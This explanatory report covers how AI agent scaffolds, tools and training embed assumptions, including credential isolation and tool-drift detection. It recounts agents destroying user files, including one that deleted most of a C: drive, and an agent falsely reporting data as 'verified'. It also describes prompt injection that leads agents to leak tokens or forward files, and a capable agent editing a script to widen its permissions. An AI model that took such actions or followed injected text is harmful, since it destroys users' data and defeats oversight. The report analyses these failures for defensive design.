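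Several checks could have prevented the loss if Gupta's explanation is right:

| Check | Effect | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the exit status of `mkdir` | Stops the agent before it moves anything | Scaffold |
| List the new folder after creating it | Reveals that the folder is missing | Model or scaffold |
| End the target with a backslash | Makes `move` fail if the folder is missing | Model, or a special tool |
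| Refuse to overwrite | Renames one file and leaves the rest in place | Scaffold |

An exit status is a number a command returns when it finishes, normally 0 for success. A scaffold can read it after every command and halt on any other value, however the model interprets the output. This works only if the system reports the failure, and the agent later wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". That was a guess, but checking whether the new folder existed would have caught a silent failure too. The agent also wrote that its security settings prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If so, an attempt to list the new folder would have failed, and that would also have been a reason to leave the files alone.

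The model can do the reading back if its instructions tell it to. In another of Roig's tasks, Granite 4 Small had to query a database and usually began by guessing the table names. It succeeded in 13 of 30 trials, but in all 30 when the instructions told it to look up the database's structure first. The model still decides on every turn whether to follow such an instruction, so for something as hard to undo as overwriting files, it is safer to have the scaffold do the check.

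Whether the scaffold can make the check depends on its tools. Anthropic points out that a general command-line tool passes every action to the scaffold as just a string of text. To tell whether a command might overwrite something, the scaffold would have to interpret that string exactly as the shell does. A dedicated tool for moving files would receive the source and target as separate values, and could refuse to run if the target was not an existing folder.

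None of the checks in the table would have helped a Cursor user who asked an agent to move a folder to another drive. According to the user's report, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the agent moved the folder and then tried to delete the empty original. Windows misread the nested quotation marks in the agent's command as an instruction to delete the whole C: drive, and the user lost about 200 GB of data. A reply on Cursor's forum to a similar report from 2026, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, describes the scenario as familiar. Confining the agent to its project folder would have protected the rest of the drive, but not Gupta's files, which were inside the project folder. A backup taken before each command would have helped in both cases if the agent could not delete it.

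### Premises about what the model cannot do

A scaffold's environment includes the model itself, so the domain assumptions, D, should include those about the model as well as those about files and shells. The assumptions about the model can become false whenever developers switch to a new one.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example from the company's own products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic's engineers therefore made the scaffold clear the window from time to time. When they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold, clearing the window had become "dead weight" because the new model didn't wrap up early.

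The resets worked as designed, and nothing crashed. But clearing or trimming the context means deciding what to keep, and it is hard to know which details a later turn will need. Anthropic warns that such irreversible choices can cause failures. Resets that helped one model could therefore make its successor perform worse.

A feature that is useless with one model can also become valuable with a newer one. One alternative to a reset is compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much compaction Anthropic allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models may be better at searching, so the gap in scores does not measure the value of compaction. But a developer who had tested compaction only on Sonnet 4.5 would have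 had good reason to leave it out.

Many scaffolds also assume that the model should read every tool result in full. If an agent needs one column of a large table, the whole table goes into its context. A developer could write a filter for that column, but would then have to predict which part of each result the model needs. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter the tool results itself, its BrowseComp accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. This is stronger evidence than the compaction scores that such a premise can hurt performance, because the model was the same in both conditions.

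### A scaffold that expected everything in one container

Anthropic's first design for its hosted agents also fixed where things were, by putting the scaffold, the session record and the sandbox in a single container, a self-contained software environment running on a server. This made file edits simple and direct, but whatever the agent worked on had to be in the container or reachable from it.

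Customers who wanted Claude to work with resources in their own private networks had to connect their network to Anthropic's or run Anthropic's scaffold themselves. Under this design, the session was also lost if the container failed. Engineers could not tell from outside whether the problem was a bug in the scaffold, a dropped network packet or a dead container, and they often could not look inside the container because it held customers' data.

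Anthropic explains that it used a single container partly because earlier models could not reason well about several working environments at once. As the models improved, the single container became the limitation.

The redesign separates the three parts. The session record sits in durable storage, so if the scaffold crashes, a new copy can read the record and resume from the last event. The scaffold runs outside the sandbox container and calls it like any other tool: it sends a name and an input and receives text. If the container fails, the scaffold reports this to the model as a tool error, and the model can request a new container. The container can now be in a customer's network, and one agent can use several containers.

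The change also made agents respond faster. Under the old design, every session waited for a container to start and copy the project's code, even if the agent never needed either. The new scaffold starts a container only when the model requests one. The median wait for the model's first token, a word or part of a word, fell by about 60%. The 95th-percentile wait, which only one session in 20 exceeds, fell by more than 90%.

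Those reductions show how much of the delay came from setting up containers in advance. They don't mean agents finish 60% sooner, since a session that needs a container still waits for it later. They also don't measure whether agents complete more tasks correctly.

### Credentials with limited permissions

The single container was also a security problem because it held access tokens, which let software use accounts and services, in the same place where Claude's code ran. An attacker could hide instructions in something the agent read, a technique called prompt injection, and get it to find and reveal the tokens. With those tokens, the attacker could start new sessions without the original restrictions.

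The usual precaution is to limit each token to a few actions. Anthropic points out that this "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token". For example, a token that lets an agent edit only one software project might be judged safe on the assumption that the agent can only change that project's code. But if another system automatically runs a script from the project with wider permissions, a more capable agent might work out that it can edit the script to make that system act for it. The token would then no longer be safe, even though its permissions hadn't changed.

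Anthropic therefore moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. For code stored in Git, a version-control system, the scaffold uses a token to set up the connection, and the agent can then send and fetch changes without handling the token. For other services, the tokens stay in a secure vault. The agent sends its request to a proxy, a separate program that fetches the right token and makes the call.

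This protection does not depend on how well the model could use a stolen token, because the agent has no access to the token. But an agent under an attacker's influence can still use the proxy to do anything the session allows. Narrow permissions are therefore still worthwhile, and whoever sets them has to judge what an agent could achieve with the actions they permit.

### How much to fix in advance

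A thin scaffold gives the model a few general tools and leaves most decisions to it. The thinnest scaffolds have no logic for any particular environment. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 49% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug-fixing tasks, using only a command line and a text editor. A thicker scaffold divides the work into stages, adds checks and controls what the model sees.

Thick scaffolds can improve results. Anthropic described one with several cooperating agents in a post dated 24 March 2026, according to First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents*. *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart* reports that a single prompt produced a prototype in 20 minutes for $9, while the three-agent version took six hours and cost $200 but produced a working application. The earlier scaffold also split the work into short "sprints". *Harness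 Design Moves, Not Shrinks* reports that Anthropic dropped the sprints with Opus 4.6 because the model no longer needed them.

The best argument for fixed checks is that small errors accumulate. Daily Dose of DS calculates that an agent with a 99% chance of success at each step completes ten steps without error about 90.4% of the time (0.99^10). Over 100 steps, the figure is 37%. If an automatic check caught nine out of ten errors and the agent then corrected them, success at each step would rise to 99.9%, and the chance of completing 100 steps would be about 90%. This assumes errors are independent, but one false premise about the environment can cause many steps to fail. The calculation still shows why even a very capable model benefits from a scaffold that reliably detects failed commands.

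Keeping the scaffold fixed can also save money. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for text that it has already processed and stored, but only if the start of the context is identical to last time. Without caching, an agent that sends the same 50,000 tokens in each of 20 turns is charged full price for a million tokens. With caching, the cost is equivalent to 145,000 tokens at full price, excluding any charge for storing the text. If the scaffold changes its tools or switches models, the next turn is charged at full price again. One such change would raise the total to the equivalent of 190,000 tokens, and a change on every turn would remove the saving.

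Safety limits are the hardest part to leave to the model. Anthropic recommends asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse, and refusing to overwrite a file that has changed since the agent last read it. But people can turn off confirmations. Fortune (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can require it to ask before particular actions, but that some let it run with fewer interruptions, partly to save time. The Cursor user who lost most of a drive's contents had also allowed commands to run automatically.

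Claude Code's auto mode is a compromise in which a second Claude model judges whether each command is safe. This interrupts people less, but it replaces a fixed rule with the assumption that the second model will recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic advises using it only for tasks where the user trusts the general direction, and still considers dedicated tools useful when the stakes are high.

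The harm a wrong assumption could do is a better guide to a scaffold's risk than how elaborate the scaffold is. Telling a model to inspect a database it would have inspected anyway wastes little or nothing. An unnecessary context reset can discard something the agent needs, and a bad guess about a credential can let an attacker in. Developers therefore have good reason to keep low-overhead checks on results, to retest every aid to the model's abilities when the model changes, and to base safety limits on what an agent can access rather than on what they think it can do.

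Retesting means running the same tasks with and without the component. Comparing scores from different setups is unreliable. *The harness is the car* quotes Anthropic as saying that infrastructure settings alone can move coding scores by "several percentage points", sometimes more than the gap between the leading models.

Even Anthropic's redesigned scaffold has a hard-coded assumption that every tool takes an input and returns text. The scaffold can pass on an error when a container dies, but if a tool returns wrong text that looks normal, the model has to find the mistake on its own.

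## Tool results that agents take as true

Checking for errors can stop an agent from building on a failed command, such as the one that left Gemini CLI without a folder. It does not help when a call succeeds but returns wrong or incomplete information. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, call this a silent failure if the call appears to succeed, the information is not good enough for the task, and nothing warns the agent or the user.

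### How a partial answer becomes a false claim

An agent looks something up in a scientific database by calling a tool. The tool is a wrapper around the database's API, the interface that other programs use to query the database. The wrapper passes on some or all of what the API returns, and the agent writes its answer from that.

Singh and colleagues use a hypothetical case in which 10,000 records match a query and the API returns only the first 1,000. The limit is sensible because it stops one query from overloading the server. The wrapper passes on the 1,000 records without the total, and the agent reports them as "the records". Each program has worked as designed, and the result was accurate until the agent described it. If the user asks whether the database holds a protein whose entry is number 4,000, the agent will say no, because it has applied the closed-world assumption to a tenth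 of the matching records.

EMDB, a public archive of structures determined by electron microscopy, holds more than 61,000 entries. Its search tool returns at most 1,000, so a broad search can miss over 98% of the entries.

### The ToolUniverse audit

ToolUniverse is a software collection that connects agents to scientific databases and programs. Singh and colleagues checked 15 of these resources by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures. They traced 52 to APIs and 25 to wrappers. Of the other 14, they could not place three, and the rest came from the resources themselves or from the agent's reading of a result. Some examples show what can go wrong at each stage:

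| Stage | What happened | False conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | ChIP-Atlas files a chemically modified form of the protein SMAD3 under plain SMAD3 | The data describe the unmodified protein |
| API | AMPSphere's website gives the predicted activity of each peptide, but its API omits it | No prediction exists |
| Wrapper | The BV-BRC wrapper drops the genome quality scores that the API returns | All the genomes are equally reliable |
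| Agent | The agent read a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 as a raw count | The score counts something |

The score in the last row is −10 log₁₀(q), where q measures statistical significance. A score of 500 therefore represents overwhelming evidence (q = 10⁻⁵⁰) rather than a count of 500.

The audit does not measure how common silent failures are. Singh and colleagues had an AI coding agent read each resource's documentation, release notes and bug reports, looking for places where the website, API and wrapper disagreed. The agent turned these suspected faults into test queries, and the researchers then reviewed 198 test cases. They confirmed 91 failures, but this 46% rate is a poor guide to ordinary queries because the agent already suspected a fault in every case. The method could also miss faults that the documents gave no sign of.

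The choice of resources adds to the uncertainty, because the paper describes the 15 as a random selection in one place and as chosen for their documented candidate failures in another. The split between stages is no more representative. Comparing documents works well for finding missing fields but poorly for finding mistakes in an agent's reasoning, so the small number of agent errors may be a result of the method.

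### Results cut short by the scaffold

The scaffold can lose information too, after the wrapper has returned it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of activity on Linux computers. The scaffold cut long tool results at a fixed number of characters, which shortened 3,827 of the 11,189 results over 720 runs. The results always listed their fields in the same order, so the cut kept removing the same ones. Among the cut results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in 4.7%. The cuts were unnecessary, since the largest prompt took up less than 6% of the context window.

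The agent sometimes reached the right answer despite losing evidence. In a controlled test, the researchers reversed the order of the fields so that the cut removed the culprit from every list. The agent still named the culprit in all 15 runs, because it was the busiest process and appeared at the top of other tables. But the agent needed a median of 76 tool calls, compared with 53 when nothing was cut. A less conspicuous culprit may leave no other evidence. With one such fault, the agent was right in three of six runs with complete results and in none of five with cut ones, but these are too few runs to be conclusive.

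These cuts left visibly broken text, which gave the model some warning, but an explicit notice seems to help more. *TurnCost* (2026) examined cases in which a coding scaffold had shortened a result. When the notice included a suggestion for narrowing the search, the agent narrowed it in its next action 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the notice indicated only that text was missing. The 44.0% figure comes from only 50 cases, and the notices were not randomly assigned.

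### How often agents adopt false results

To find out what agents do with complete but false results, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tools and corrupted what the tools returned:

- For web search, another model rewrote the search results to support a fixed wrong answer, such as naming the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current one.
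- A sub-agent, a second model to which the agent can delegate work, summarised papers and novels. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one.
- A code executor did arithmetic. The researchers multiplied or divided its output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of cases with a false tool result in which the agent's final answer contained the false content. A high rate does not prove misplaced trust, because people give agents tools to supply what the models do not know. The researchers therefore also calculated an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

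| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents were much less likely to adopt implausible errors. Adoption fell to 12.6% when the search results contained absurd substitutions, such as giving the chancellor's name as "11". In arithmetic, agents adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that had the right sign and 14.7% of those that had the wrong sign.

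Deferring to a search result can be reasonable even when the model's own answer is right. A model cannot tell from memory whether Germany has changed chancellors since the model's training ended. But the override rate was 53.9% even for facts that never change. All 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

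Two features of the experiment probably raised these rates. For searches, the researchers removed the correct answer and made every altered result support the same false one, so an agent could not expose the error by searching again. For arithmetic, they instructed the agent to use the code executor. When six of the models received the same wrong numbers in the user's message instead, they adopted 1.8% of them, compared with 40.2% from the tool. The two set-ups differed in other ways, but the models could evidently do much of the arithmetic themselves.

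Failing to notice the problem only partly explains these errors. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in about 88% and 96% of the arithmetic runs where they then adopted a wrong number. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of answers with false content included a warning to the user, and one model, Muse, wrote most of those warnings.

A smaller test used 90 of the search questions and four leading models: Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Their adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3% and their override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. The differences between these models mean little with so few questions, and each override rate is based on a single attempt without the tool. Still, the results suggest that the problem was not limited to small or cheap models.

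Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are less likely to accept false tool results. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave small Qwen models a tool that classified items in a network. Agreement with the tool rose from 60% to 98% as the models grew from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Agreement is not necessarily an error, since a specialised classifier may well be better at the task than a small language model.

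### When trusting a tool is right

Developers add tools to correct a model's mistakes and fill gaps in its knowledge, so an agent that distrusted its tools would often do worse. Six of the models that Yang and colleagues tested answered about 53% of the search questions correctly from memory and 94.2% with accurate search results.

Models can also rely too little on their tools. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models that write and run code to solve mathematics problems. In one case, the code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model followed its own reasoning and answered 18. Ignoring correct results accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination of model and test they analysed.

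How reliable a tool must be depends on how much the model knows without it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, ran the same agents with accurate search results, misleading results and no information at all. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with accurate results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading ones. If a share r of questions gets accurate results and the rest get misleading ones, searching is better than not searching when

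44.8r + 4.7(1 − r) > 22.3

which means r must exceed about 0.44. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 under the same three conditions, so for GPT-4o the share must exceed about 0.79. A model that knows more has more to lose from a bad source. Both models are old, and the calculation assumes that a bad search stays bad. When only the first result was misleading and later ones were accurate, Qwen's score recovered to 39.1.

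### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tried three added instructions on six models. The second column below shows accuracy when search worked properly, and the others show how often the models adopted false results.

| Instruction | Accuracy with correct search results | Adoption: search | Adoption: sub-agent | Adoption: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
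| Compare results with what you know | 90.9% | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicts with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose conflicts to the user | 93.3% | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Telling agents to compare tool results with their own knowledge reduced adoption of false results most for search and sub-agents, but it also made agents reject correct information. When all search results were correct, the instruction cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 90.7% to 71.5%. On questions that allow a direct comparison, it lowered adoption of false search results by an average of 5.3 points and accuracy with correct ones by 3.3. Even if every false answer it prevented became a correct one, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 38% of search results were false, and a search tool with that error rate would need replacing.

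Telling agents to verify conflicts barely reduced accuracy and is the better default, although agents still accepted most false search results. The instruction might work better outside the experiment, where another search can sometimes find the correct information.

Labeling search results as having low reliability reduced adoption only slightly, from 75.4% to 70.3%, and it requires knowing which results deserve the label. Training was less successful. The best result came from teaching Qwen3-30B to prefer answers that resisted false results, which lowered adoption by 4.7 points but also lowered accuracy with correct results by 1.7 points.

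Xu and colleagues gained more by adjusting trust case by case. Their software calculates the model's confidence in the code it wrote as the geometric mean of the highest probability at each token. Above a threshold, it prompts the model to accept the code's output, and below it, to reconsider. This raised average scores on five mathematics tests by 4.1 to 7.5 points. The method works when the most likely fault is in the model's code. It would not detect a broken code executor, because the model could be just as confident in code that the executor then ran wrongly.

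### Why a second check can repeat the first error

When an agent checks a doubtful result, the check may share the original fault. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested this with questions about small tables of data. Their software altered what a tool returned but left the table unchanged. In one example, Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the tool reported that amount for Store A. Checking that the amount is plausible would not catch the error, so the agent has to look at the original rows.

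When only the first tool result was false, trying again worked well. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of tasks with one attempt, and on all of them when it started afresh and the researchers used the second answer. When they instead gave the model its first answer and told it to check it, it succeeded on 90%. Human reviewers rated the two methods equally on a small subset, so the checking instruction may not have done harm, but it had no clear advantage over a plain retry.

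Results were different when later tool calls could also return false results. In 1,572 such runs, Tao and Yin's scoring software found 101 in which the agent made a relevant check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those 101, every relevant check had itself returned altered data. In a separate experiment, retries succeeded in 48 of 48 cases when the new evidence was correct and in none of 48 when it was all corrupted.

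If a tool is wrong at random 10% of the time, two independent calls will both be wrong 1% of the time. But if the errors come from a stale copy of the data, the second call will repeat the first one's error, and both will be wrong 10% of the time. The A320's two signs of being on the ground were not independent either.

An agent can reduce this risk by checking through a different route. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for finding faults in cloud computing that must use two different tools before it reaches a conclusion. If a log-fetching tool returns nothing, for example, the system might read the log files directly. When a tool silently returned empty text, RIVA succeeded on 50.0% of tasks, compared with 27.3% for a standard agent. But it also did better when every tool worked (43.8% against 28.0%), mostly because it divides the work between two agents,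 so cross-checking can explain only part of the improvement.

A check also has to test the right thing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case where Gemini 3 Flash called a tool named "verify_wellness_evidence" and then reported that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment". The problem with the data was that the recorded movements were physically implausible, and the tool did not check for that.

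### Tools that change after approval

Organisations often review a tool once and then let agents keep using it. This assumes that the tool will keep behaving as it did during the review. Developers try to ensure this by pinning the version, which means always installing the same release of the software.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, measured how well pinning works. They recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They then sent the same requests 11 times over 11 weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the pinned versions had not changed:

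- Three weather tools returned legitimately updated content.
- A tool that recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation drifted until, by day 55, its responses differed completely from the originals.
- Three tools began to word their error messages differently after a reinstallation, because they accepted a range of versions of another software component.

The researchers found no evidence of malice. Pinning fixes only the pinned code, and these tools also depended on remote services and third-party software.

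ProbeID, their remedy, stores a tool's responses to many test requests at the time of approval. Before an agent uses the tool, ProbeID sends a secret random selection of those requests again and blocks the tool if the answers differ too much. If a changed tool gives different answers to a share φ of inputs, the chance that at least one of m random requests reveals the change is

1 − (1 − φ)^m

If a tool changes 5% of its answers, ProbeID would detect the change about 81% of the time with 32 requests and about 96% of the time with 64. These rates apply to tools that normally give identical answers to identical requests. For other tools, ProbeID has to tolerate some variation, which can hide a small change.

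Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID on 16 agent tasks after replacing approved tools with altered versions. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the altered behaviour. The benchmark's task-success score was 100% with or without the wrong values, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed them. ProbeID may also block a legitimate update that improves a tool until someone records new reference answers.

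### When a tool result contains instructions

Prompt injection exploits a different assumption. Instructions and tool results reach the model in the same context, and the model has to determine which parts to follow. A developer who adds outside text to that context without further protection assumes that nobody hostile wrote it. That may be reasonable for a company's own stock database, but not for incoming email or public web pages, which strangers can write.

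Tao and Yin distinguish injected instructions from the false data in their experiments. A false revenue figure makes the agent's answer wrong but leaves its task unchanged, whereas an injected instruction is meant to change the task. Checking facts is therefore a poor defence against injection, because a web page can contain both accurate opening hours and an instruction for any agent reading it to forward the user's files.

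Hostile text can also reach the agent before it calls a tool. Agents choose tools largely by reading their descriptions, and Chen and colleagues point out that attackers can edit these descriptions in public registries. An attacker can copy a trusted tool's description and attach it to different software. ProbeID would detect the substitute if it gave different answers from the trusted tool, but not if it answered correctly while secretly sending the user's messages elsewhere.

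Developers can label outside text as untrusted and train models to ignore instructions in it, but these defences depend on the model detecting the attack. Narrow permissions can limit the damage even when the model misses one. An agent that only summarises email from strangers, for example, doesn't need access to the user's other files or the ability to send anything. If the user also wants it to reply and attach documents, it needs both permissions, and an attacker could use them too.

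## Assumptions that models absorb from labels, data and simulators

An agent can misread an accurate tool result because the model interpreting it has its own unwritten assumptions. It picks these up during training, and they are as fixed as hard-coded assumptions unless the model keeps learning during use.

### Four routes into a model

Labels reflect the categories of the people who apply them. If annotators have to label a person pushing a bicycle as either a pedestrian or a cyclist, the detector learns their convention as if it were a fact. A label can also be a proxy for something nobody recorded. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. Its developers trained it to predict medical costs, on the premise that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white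 patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm already predicted costs well, and predicting them more accurately would not have removed this disparity.

Data reflects the conditions and period in which it was collected. Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, describe a Siemens device that attaches to an electric motor and detects cooling faults. A broken fan blade reduces the airflow and also makes the motor vibrate, so a model trained mainly on broken blades can learn that vibration means a cooling fault. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI for science, warns that several defensible ways of processing raw measurements into a dataset can give equal accuracy but imply different mechanisms.

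A simulator contains its designers' simplifications of physics and human behavior. For example, some driving simulators replay recorded traffic, so the other cars follow their original paths whatever the simulated car does. A system trained in such a simulator can learn that other drivers never give way. The designers wrote the simulator's rules, but the trained system learns only from the effects of those rules, and its developers may never have read the rules themselves.

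A model's architecture and training objective favour some patterns over others. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained networks to classify strings of brackets. A nesting rule (the brackets are properly nested) and a counting rule (there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets) gave the same answers on the training data, but they differ on strings such as ")(", which satisfies only the counting rule. Of 270 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, 66 applied the counting rule consistently to new strings. Sixty-one of those had one layer, five had three and none had two. LSTMs, an older type of network, consistently applied the nesting rule once they had learned the task. A developer who chooses a one-layer transformer for speed may therefore also affect which rule the model learns.

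### Why held-out data cannot choose between two rules

Developers usually check a model on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but plays no part in training. The expected error, or risk, of a predictor f on that source is

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here P is the distribution the examples come from, x is an input, y is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Training is underspecified if it could return many predictors with about equally low risk. These predictors can disagree wherever P supplies little or no data, and a held-out test drawn from P provides little or no information about those cases.

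A simplified version of the motor shows how this happens. Let h be 1 if the motor is hot and 0 if not, let v be 1 if it vibrates, and let y be 1 if it has a cooling fault. Every fault in the data comes from a broken fan blade, so h = v = y in every example. The model computes the score w_h·h + w_v·v and raises an alarm if it exceeds 0.5. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly:

| Heat weight, vibration weight | Held-out error | Blocked air intake (hot, no vibration) | Loose mounting (vibration, not hot) |
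|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.9: correct alarm | 0.1: correctly silent |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5: missed fault | 0.5: correctly silent |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0.1: missed fault | 0.9: false alarm |

The starting weights determine which row the developer gets. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. Because h and v are always equal in the data, both weights get the same adjustment at every step, so the difference between them never changes. Weights that start at 0.4 and −0.4 end at 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones, and developers normally set starting weights at random.

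A million more examples of broken fan blades would not help determine the weights, but one example of a hot, motionless motor with a blocked intake would, because only a heat weight of 1 fits it exactly. Heyn and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in workshops with Siemens engineers, and wrote a requirement that the training data include mechanical faults that cause vibration without a cooling fault. Another option is to penalise large weights during training. This removes the influence of the initial weights, but it pulls the two weights towards equality, so the model misses the blocked intake.

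### Experiments that change only the random seed

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the standard statement of the problem. One of its examples is a textbook model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day whether β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, or β is 0.45 per day and D is 4 days. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 12% in the second.

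D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The researchers also trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on images from familiar types. The test with the unfamiliar camera type had only 287 images, but chance would not readily explain the difference in spread (p = 0.007).

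The paper distinguishes underspecification from cases where the training data rewards the wrong pattern. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so it improved predictions on the training source, and training any copy to predict well there would favour using it. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a good predictor and a bad one fit the data equally well, and training may return either. Developers could then train several copies and keep one that passes a test on the new camera, whereas they would have to change the data to fix the reliance on ink.

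Later experiments found that models can disagree even without a new camera. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers on five kinds of medical image. They trained 50 copies for each combination of dataset and architecture, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, all but two copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell models to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound models. The predicted diagnosis for these images depended on the random starting weights. These figures include images on which only one copy differed, so a typical pair of copies disagreed less often.

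Copies of a larger network agreed more often only when the larger network was also more accurate. On breast ultrasounds, a larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of images with unanimous predictions by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, accuracy and agreement barely changed. Lockfisch and colleagues also found images that every copy got wrong in the same way. Comparing copies can reveal an assumption that varies with the random seed, but not one that all the copies absorbed from the same labels or data.

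Language models can also learn different grammar rules from the same data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb, or move the first one. The rules give different results for a sentence such as "The dog that can swim has eaten", which the second rule turns into "Can the dog that swim has eaten?". *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence was consistent across random seeds, but on new kinds some runs kept switching between the rules throughout training.

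Scale may reduce the influence of the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger language models trained from different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller ones never did. But models that agree may all be making the same assumption. Developers sometimes ask a coding model for several solutions and treat differences between them as a sign that the request was ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this on short Python tasks whose descriptions lacked details. Depending on the model and benchmark, all ten solutions behaved identically in 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, so comparing them would not have revealed that details were missing.

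### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the orbits and also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses could not address. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn something like Newton's law.

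Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained a transformer to predict the next position of each body. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The simulator left out the planets' pull on one another because it is small, so no model could learn that pull from this data. Yet the pull is large enough that astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846 through its effect on the orbit of Uranus.

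To find out what the model had learned, the researchers observed how it generalised from a few examples. They made 100 small datasets in which the value to be predicted was a simple function of the Newtonian state, meaning the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned (trained further) a separate copy of the model on each dataset, then measured how similarly the copies treated pairs of new inputs:

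I(x_i, x_j) = −E_D[(m_D(x_i) − m_D(x_j))²]

Here m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, and E_D is the average over the datasets. A value near 0 means that the copies made similar predictions for the two inputs. If the model relied on the Newtonian state, the value should be near 0 for inputs with similar states. But the copies often made different predictions for such inputs, and they often made similar predictions for inputs with very different states.

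The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They then used software to search for a short formula that matched the model's predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not involve distance. A simple method given the true masses and distances recovered the correct law every time.

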